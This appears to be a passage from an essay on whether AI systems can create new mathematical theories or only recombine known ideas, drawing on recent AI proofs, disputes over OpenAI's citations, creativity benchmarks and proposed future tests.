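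The essay says neither kind required an extensive new theory. Its two authors accept that choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, but they have not seen an AI system work out which objects are central to a question and build a theory of them. They expect to see this eventually, and guess it will be "sooner rather than later".

Their main example of a counterexample disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Levent Alpöge obtained this counterexample from Claude before he worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The rule (x, y) → (x + y², y) stretches every small area by the same factor, 1, and subtracting y² undoes it. The rule (x, y) → (x², y) stretches areas by 2x, which varies from place to place, and it cannot be undone because 3 and −3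 both give 9. The conjecture was that if a rule stretches by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another rule of this kind will undo it.

Claude's counterexample uses three numbers instead of two. One can quickly check such an example by calculating the stretching factor and showing that two different inputs give the same output. The hard part was finding the right rule among a vast number of candidates. The essay attributes the discovery to a mix of learned intuition and extensive search.

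### OpenAI's ten results

The best case for the narrower claim comes from ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, all from an early version of its model Astra. The announcement stated that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. That figure excludes failed attempts, and Noam Brown of OpenAI says in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the company also tried other major problems without success.

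One of the results settled whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the twists of a Rubik's cube. It is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are sofic. There are infinitely many of them, but 1,000 points in a circle can imitate the small ones, with "add 3" represented by a shift of three places. Shifting by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as shifting by 5, just as 2 + 3 = 5. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a group that was not sofic, until Astra constructed one.

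The news stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read the proof as he would have read a person's. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The announcement said people had been stuck, but Fournier-Facio objected that the two papers showed otherwise. He blamed OpenAI's publicity and thought its mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, which employs the 2016 paper's author, confirms that the manuscript names both papers as its main inputs to this part of the proof.

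The complaint about sphere packing was more serious. Astra lowered the best general upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. The previous limit dated from 1978, according to a Forbes report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026). The proof uses the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function as a combination of powers. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had used the transform on the same class of functions in 2016, but OpenAI did not cite them.

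In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) wrote that OpenAI had presented this as its first new idea, although a web search for the obvious terms returned his paper first. He suggested that either OpenAI had been careless or its model had absorbed the literature so completely that it could not trace where an idea came from. He told Scientific American that the pattern "points to research misconduct".

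Accounts differ on how much the borrowed argument contributed. Scientific American writes that the proof depends on it. Miller says he is "deeply impressed" by the result and compares OpenAI to an academic who announces something stunning while plagiarising "less-critical details". If he is right, more of the proof may be original than the magazine's account suggests.

OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the announcement. The new version, as reproduced by Human Progress, says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". On 16 August, Miller was still waiting for an answer to his own messages.

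AInauten's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* reports that Thom later also suspected that conversations he and his colleagues had with ChatGPT before the announcement might have contributed to OpenAI's success. If so, people may have supplied part of the combination as well as the ideas being combined, though outsiders can't check this. Scientific American reported a similar argument about credit after OpenAI's September result on fluid flow, when the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas belonged to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba.

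A missing citation makes a proof look more original than it is, though it doesn't make the proof easier to find. Readers therefore need specialists to tell them what was new, and a specialist did so in detail for another of the ten results. That result concerns a game in which two players who cannot communicate each answer questions from a referee. Suppose they can win a single game at most 90% of the time, and the referee makes them play 100 games at once. If they had to treat the games separately, their chance of winning all 100 would be at most 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. They may do better by linking their answers across games, especially if they share entangled quantum particles.

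Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that even with entanglement the chance falls towards zero as the number of games grows, but his bound fell much more slowly than the exponential one Astra later proved. Yuen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped and then uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know between them. At the crucial point he found an unexplained "leap of intuition", and he could not tell whether some broader theory would have made it the obvious step. This closely fits the essay's description, since the problem was solved without producing a new theory.

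Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. He thought the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one problem. Different arguments led to the same results, which suggests that existing mathematics was already sufficient to reach them.

### Why so many counterexamples?

A few days after the announcement, Gowers (2026) asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether language models have a special talent for counterexamples. He agreed that most of their famous results up to then were examples or counterexamples. But he found it surprisingly hard to say what a counterexample is, partly because whether something counts as one depends on what people believed beforehand.

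One of Astra's results illustrates this. It concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, six points are enough to force a triangle whose sides all have the same colour. Astra showed that as k increases, the number of points required grows faster than any exponential. This was a counterexample for mathematicians who had expected exponential growth, but for Gowers it was an example of something he had weakly expected, because he had once worked on the problem from the direction that turned out to be right.

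At least four of the ten results are general statements, including the limit on sphere packing, which applies to every possible packing. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, proved in October, and the Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, are also general statements, so the essay's first category covers much less of the record than it did in August. Its second category covers more, since experts described the October proof as a synthesis of known ideas.

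Gowers's own explanation, like Litt's for the unit distance disproof, is partly that language models have read widely. They also work fast enough to make many failed attempts. They should therefore do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. People should keep an advantage where there are too many possibilities to try and someone has to sense early which approaches are worth pursuing. A mathematician who can discard eight of every ten options at each of 30 steps has about a billion routes left to check instead of 10^30.

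He called this ability a "nose" and had the impression that ChatGPT did not quite have it. The model often wrote that it had reduced his problem to a narrower question. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress. He did not rule out that models would develop a nose within a year or two.

This version of the claim is about how models search and has little to do with whether their ideas are new. If it is right, the problems left to people will be those with long proofs and many tempting wrong turns. Gowers pointed out that this is hard to test, because a model's idea that looks like the product of deep thought may be borrowed from a person's similar argument in the literature. He proposed testing weaker models shielded from much of the literature.

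### One proof at three levels of detail

As with contest problems, whether a research problem belongs to a familiar category depends on how broadly the categories are defined. The Rényi Institute's account of the non-sofic group lets readers try broader and narrower categories on a single proof.

In 2016, Gábor Kun showed that if a finite network approximates a group with a kind of rigidity called property (T), the network can be changed slightly so that it splits into expanders. These are networks so well connected that cutting a few links cannot separate a large part. Kun and Thom later added a second group whose moves can be made before or after those of the first with the same result. They showed that if a sufficiently good approximation is built on a single expander, the second group must satisfy a strict condition. The two theorems cannot be combined directly, because Kun's gives many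 expanders and the later one requires a single expander.

Astra found a way to match the separate expanders and extract one from them. For the second group, it then chose a version of Thompson's group V, which violates the condition. A sofic imitation would therefore lead to a contradiction, so the group cannot be sofic.

A celebrated human result makes a good comparison. Each way of measuring length in a space has its own "unit ball", the set of points at length 1 or less. In the plane it may be a disc, a square or some other symmetrical shape. Mathematicians wanted to know how different two unit balls can be in n dimensions, meaning how many times larger you must make one to enclose the other, after tilting and skewing it as favourably as possible. Fritz John's theorem implies that the answer is at most n. The standard shapes differ by only about √n, so in 100 dimensions the answer might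 seem to be near 10, though John's theorem allows up to 100.

In 1981 Gluskin showed that some pairs differ by a fixed fraction of n. He took the points one unit along each axis, added some random points at the same distance from the centre, included the opposites of all these points, and formed the smallest convex shape containing them. Two shapes made this way are very likely to be far apart. Gowers calls the idea "beautiful and highly influential".

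| Level of detail | Non-sofic group (2026) | Gluskin's shapes (1981) | Familiar at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find an object that lacks a property | Find two objects that are very different | Yes |
| Strategy | Join Kun's theorem to Kun and Thom's | Choose the objects at random | The parts were |
| Decisive step | Match the separate expanders to obtain one | Build the shapes from the axes and random points, and prove that two of them usually differ greatly | No |

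Astra's proof and Gluskin's are both new instances of a very old category when classified by their goals, but not when classified by their decisive steps. The Rényi Institute has an interest in emphasising its own researcher's contribution, so its statement that the matching method is new carries some weight. A sceptic can use either classification, but has to use the same one for both proofs.

Jeffrey Heninger, a sceptic, met this difficulty in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024), which argued that neural networks can recombine the ideas in their inputs brilliantly but never add a new one, whereas people can do both. Chess programs were an awkward case for this argument because they advanced edge pawns in the middle of the game more often than grandmasters did, and the grandmasters then learned the strategy from them. Heninger counts this as a recombination of chess moves, not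 a new strategy. He admits that if we could redescribe every new idea as a search through smaller parts, lacking the human kind of creativity would hardly restrict a machine. He replies that some sets of parts are too large to search, but concedes that his claim about how the programs found their strategies may not be testable.

His argument from the design of neural networks has the same weakness. Each layer of a network combines numbers from the layer before, but a combination of familiar numbers may represent an unfamiliar idea, just as familiar letters can spell a new word.

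The claim about familiar categories therefore can't be tested unless someone first specifies how detailed the categories should be. The essay's other claim, that AI systems have not built new theories, is easier to test. Mathematicians developed the concept of a group partly because they could not find a formula for the solutions of equations of degree five, and then used it in many other subjects. A historian can trace how that happened, and could do the same for a concept from an AI system.

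### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help to locate the disagreement:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as the inventor of the sofa bed did.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as a chess player does with a new opening.
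- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of things that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180°.

In these terms, the narrower claim is that AI systems are capable of the first two kinds but not the third. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two with 1,859 programming problems.

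For combinational creativity, a language model merged working code from different areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms, into one program, then wrote a problem that the program would solve. For exploratory creativity, one model solved a problem and another banned the method it had used. They repeated this until the solver could no longer find a solution. If the task were to add up a list of numbers, for instance, the first ban might rule out the built-in sum function and the second might rule out loops.

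The score multiplies two quantities:

creativity = quality × novelty

Quality measures whether the program passes its tests, and novelty measures how much its code differs from the programs it was built from or, in problems with bans, from the solution written without the bans. A program that fails its tests scores zero, however novel its code is. This avoids what happened in the machine-learning competitions, where solutions to the wrong problem received the highest novelty ratings.

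Larger models were much better at combination but only slightly better at exploration. Their solutions were more often correct but closer to the usual ones. Letting a model reason at length helped with exploration but not with combination.

The first finding matches the pattern in mathematics, where the most successful AI proofs have drawn on distant fields. It also gives sceptics a reason to doubt that larger models alone will produce new theories. But the effect of reasoning weakens that doubt, because the systems behind the results of late 2026 reason for far longer than those in the study. The novelty score mostly measures how much two pieces of code differ, and different programs can contain the same idea, though the ranking agreed fairly well with that of human experts. The study did not test transformational creativity. A benchmark for it would be hard to write, because the designers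 would have to mark answers that break their own rules.

### Small experiments on forming concepts

Researchers have begun to test concept formation on a small scale. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) asked whether a language model could discover zero. They trained models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 system, on 10,000 sums with the digits 1 to 9, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared only at the end of results such as 10. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

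None of the models learned to do these sums, whether or not they had first learned English from text without arithmetic in it. Two models with a billion parameters each, about eight times as many, also failed. But when 64 of the 10,000 examples were sums involving zero, the model that knew English got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as a model that had not learned English.

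The researchers also left out each of the other digits in turn. Models performed best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9. One explanation they offer is that a model can fill a gap between familiar numbers but cannot go beyond the smallest or largest of them. Kimuya and colleagues place their Novelty Horizon at a similar boundary.

The experiment is a hard test of small models and provides little evidence about large ones. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They also had to guess that the symbol at the end of 10 stands for nothing when it appears alone, which is partly a matter of notation. People also took a long time to define zero as a number. Zeng and colleagues note that about 2,400 years passed between the symbol's Babylonian origins and Brahmagupta's definition in 628.

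In *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?*, Gao and Bi (2026) of Meta came closer to what mathematicians do. They devised families of probability problems, each with an unpublished theorem that makes the problems easy, and checked that the models could not state the theorem in advance. One family involves coloured beads that move around a ring at random. A large open model, Qwen3-235B, studied practice problems, ran programs on small cases and wrote down a theory. A smaller model then attempted new problems with the help of that theory, with the researchers' own theorem, or with neither. The measure of success was

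recovery = (accuracy with the model's theory − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with the human theorem − accuracy with none)

For the beads, accuracy was 2% with no theory, 78% with the human theorem and 47% on average with the model's theories. The model's theories therefore recovered 45 of the 76 percentage points gained with the human theorem, or about 60%. In two of three attempts, the model found the hidden condition. On another family it recovered 48%. Two of its three theories were complete, but the third contained a wrong formula that reduced the solver's accuracy from 37% to 1%. On the remaining family it recovered almost nothing. It sometimes found the right form for the answer but missed the condition that makes the form usable.

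When the models could write theories without first running any code, they only guessed. This resembles the finding from altered formal systems, where models detected that the rules had changed but had difficulty describing how. Still, the successes are evidence against a strict version of the narrower claim, because the model inferred a general rule from cases, and that rule could not have been in its training data. The rule was a single theorem, though, not a new branch of mathematics, and people had designed the problems so that there was a theorem to find.

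There may also be a reason why machines would seldom form new concepts even if they could. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that people invent concepts because their memory and patience are limited. John Napier complained in 1614 that nothing was more tedious than long multiplications, and he devised logarithms, which replace multiplication with addition. To multiply 100 by 1,000, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 and gets 10⁵. In Aenugu's account, looking for a new concept is worthwhile when

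cost of finding it + cost of solving the problem with it < cost of solving the problem without it

A computer makes the right-hand side small. Claude could write a proof of 17 million lines, whereas Napier found long multiplication by hand too tedious to continue. Gowers similarly argues that models which can search so widely have little incentive to learn which branches to ignore. He suggests penalising them in training for exploring too many dead ends, and Aenugu suggests giving them limits more like those of people. Her evidence for the theory comes from historical episodes rather than experiments, and she considers it an open question whether language models can form new abstractions. If she is right, the lack of new concepts so far may be due more to how developers train these systems than to limits on what the systems could do.

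### Tests still to come

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as "open-ended innovation".

Tests of invention will be difficult to score. In the earlier ARC tests, the designers hid a rule and the solver had to find it. If they hide an invention in the same way, a system that succeeds will have rediscovered something its testers already knew. One alternative would be to score how useful an invention is. For example, a system might devise its own tool or notation in one set of tasks, and the testers could then measure how much the invention shortens the solutions to unseen tasks.

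Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, it would be hard to argue that the model had only solved a familiar kind of problem, since people already agree that general relativity was a new theory.

A 1906 cutoff would test Zahavy's view better than a 1911 cutoff. Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, and mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces. A model with a 1911 cutoff could be trained on both, so it would start with the assumption that Zahavy thinks language models could not choose for themselves. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern model, and the model might fail because it had learned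 too little physics. Testers would also have to check the training data for text written after the cutoff, as the builders of the 1913 language model did.

Heninger listed several tests of the same type. He would be surprised if, by 2050, an AI system that fits classical theories of physics to data invented quantum mechanics, or if one trained on Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry. Another test is whether an image model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art could invent cubism. He wrote down his predictions and gave a date, which few sceptics have done. The geometry test looks the most practical, since a computer can check the proofs and the training data can be small and clean.

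He cites Nicaraguan Sign Language as a human comparison. A school for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in 1977 with 40 pupils, had 400 by 1983, and employed nobody who could teach them to sign. A linguist who visited in 1986 found that the pupils had created a language with its own grammar. Heninger thinks a few hundred children had too little time to find a grammar by trial and error. People often form new concepts in groups and over years, as these pupils did, so a fair test would give many copies of a model a long time to work together.

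### What each side should accept

The essay on Schneier's site says that AI systems have not *yet* built a new theory, so one clear example would make it out of date. A sceptic who thinks they never will should accept the same example as a refutation. To count as a clear example, the theory would have to come from a system to which nobody had suggested it. Specialists would have to search for precedents at a level of detail they had agreed on beforehand, and find none that was close. Other people would then have to use the theory on problems it was not made for.

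Gowers has said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without taking three in a line. The new bounds were far better than any before, the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a burst of further work followed. A sceptic should not reject a concept like that for combining older ones at some level, since the concepts of a group and a logarithm do too.

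The unit distance disproof meets part of this standard. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers that built on it, including work on how much two computers must communicate to solve a geometric problem. But its main ingredients came from earlier papers, so it fails the requirement about precedents.

Those who reject the narrower claim should also say what would change their minds. A single failure to come up with zero or general relativity would not be enough, because the model or its training data would be small. Repeated failure would count for much more if the model had been trained on enough old physics to solve the ordinary problems of that period and had ample time and computing power. A long run of AI proofs would also count for much more if the problems were chosen in advance and experts found only existing techniques in the proofs.
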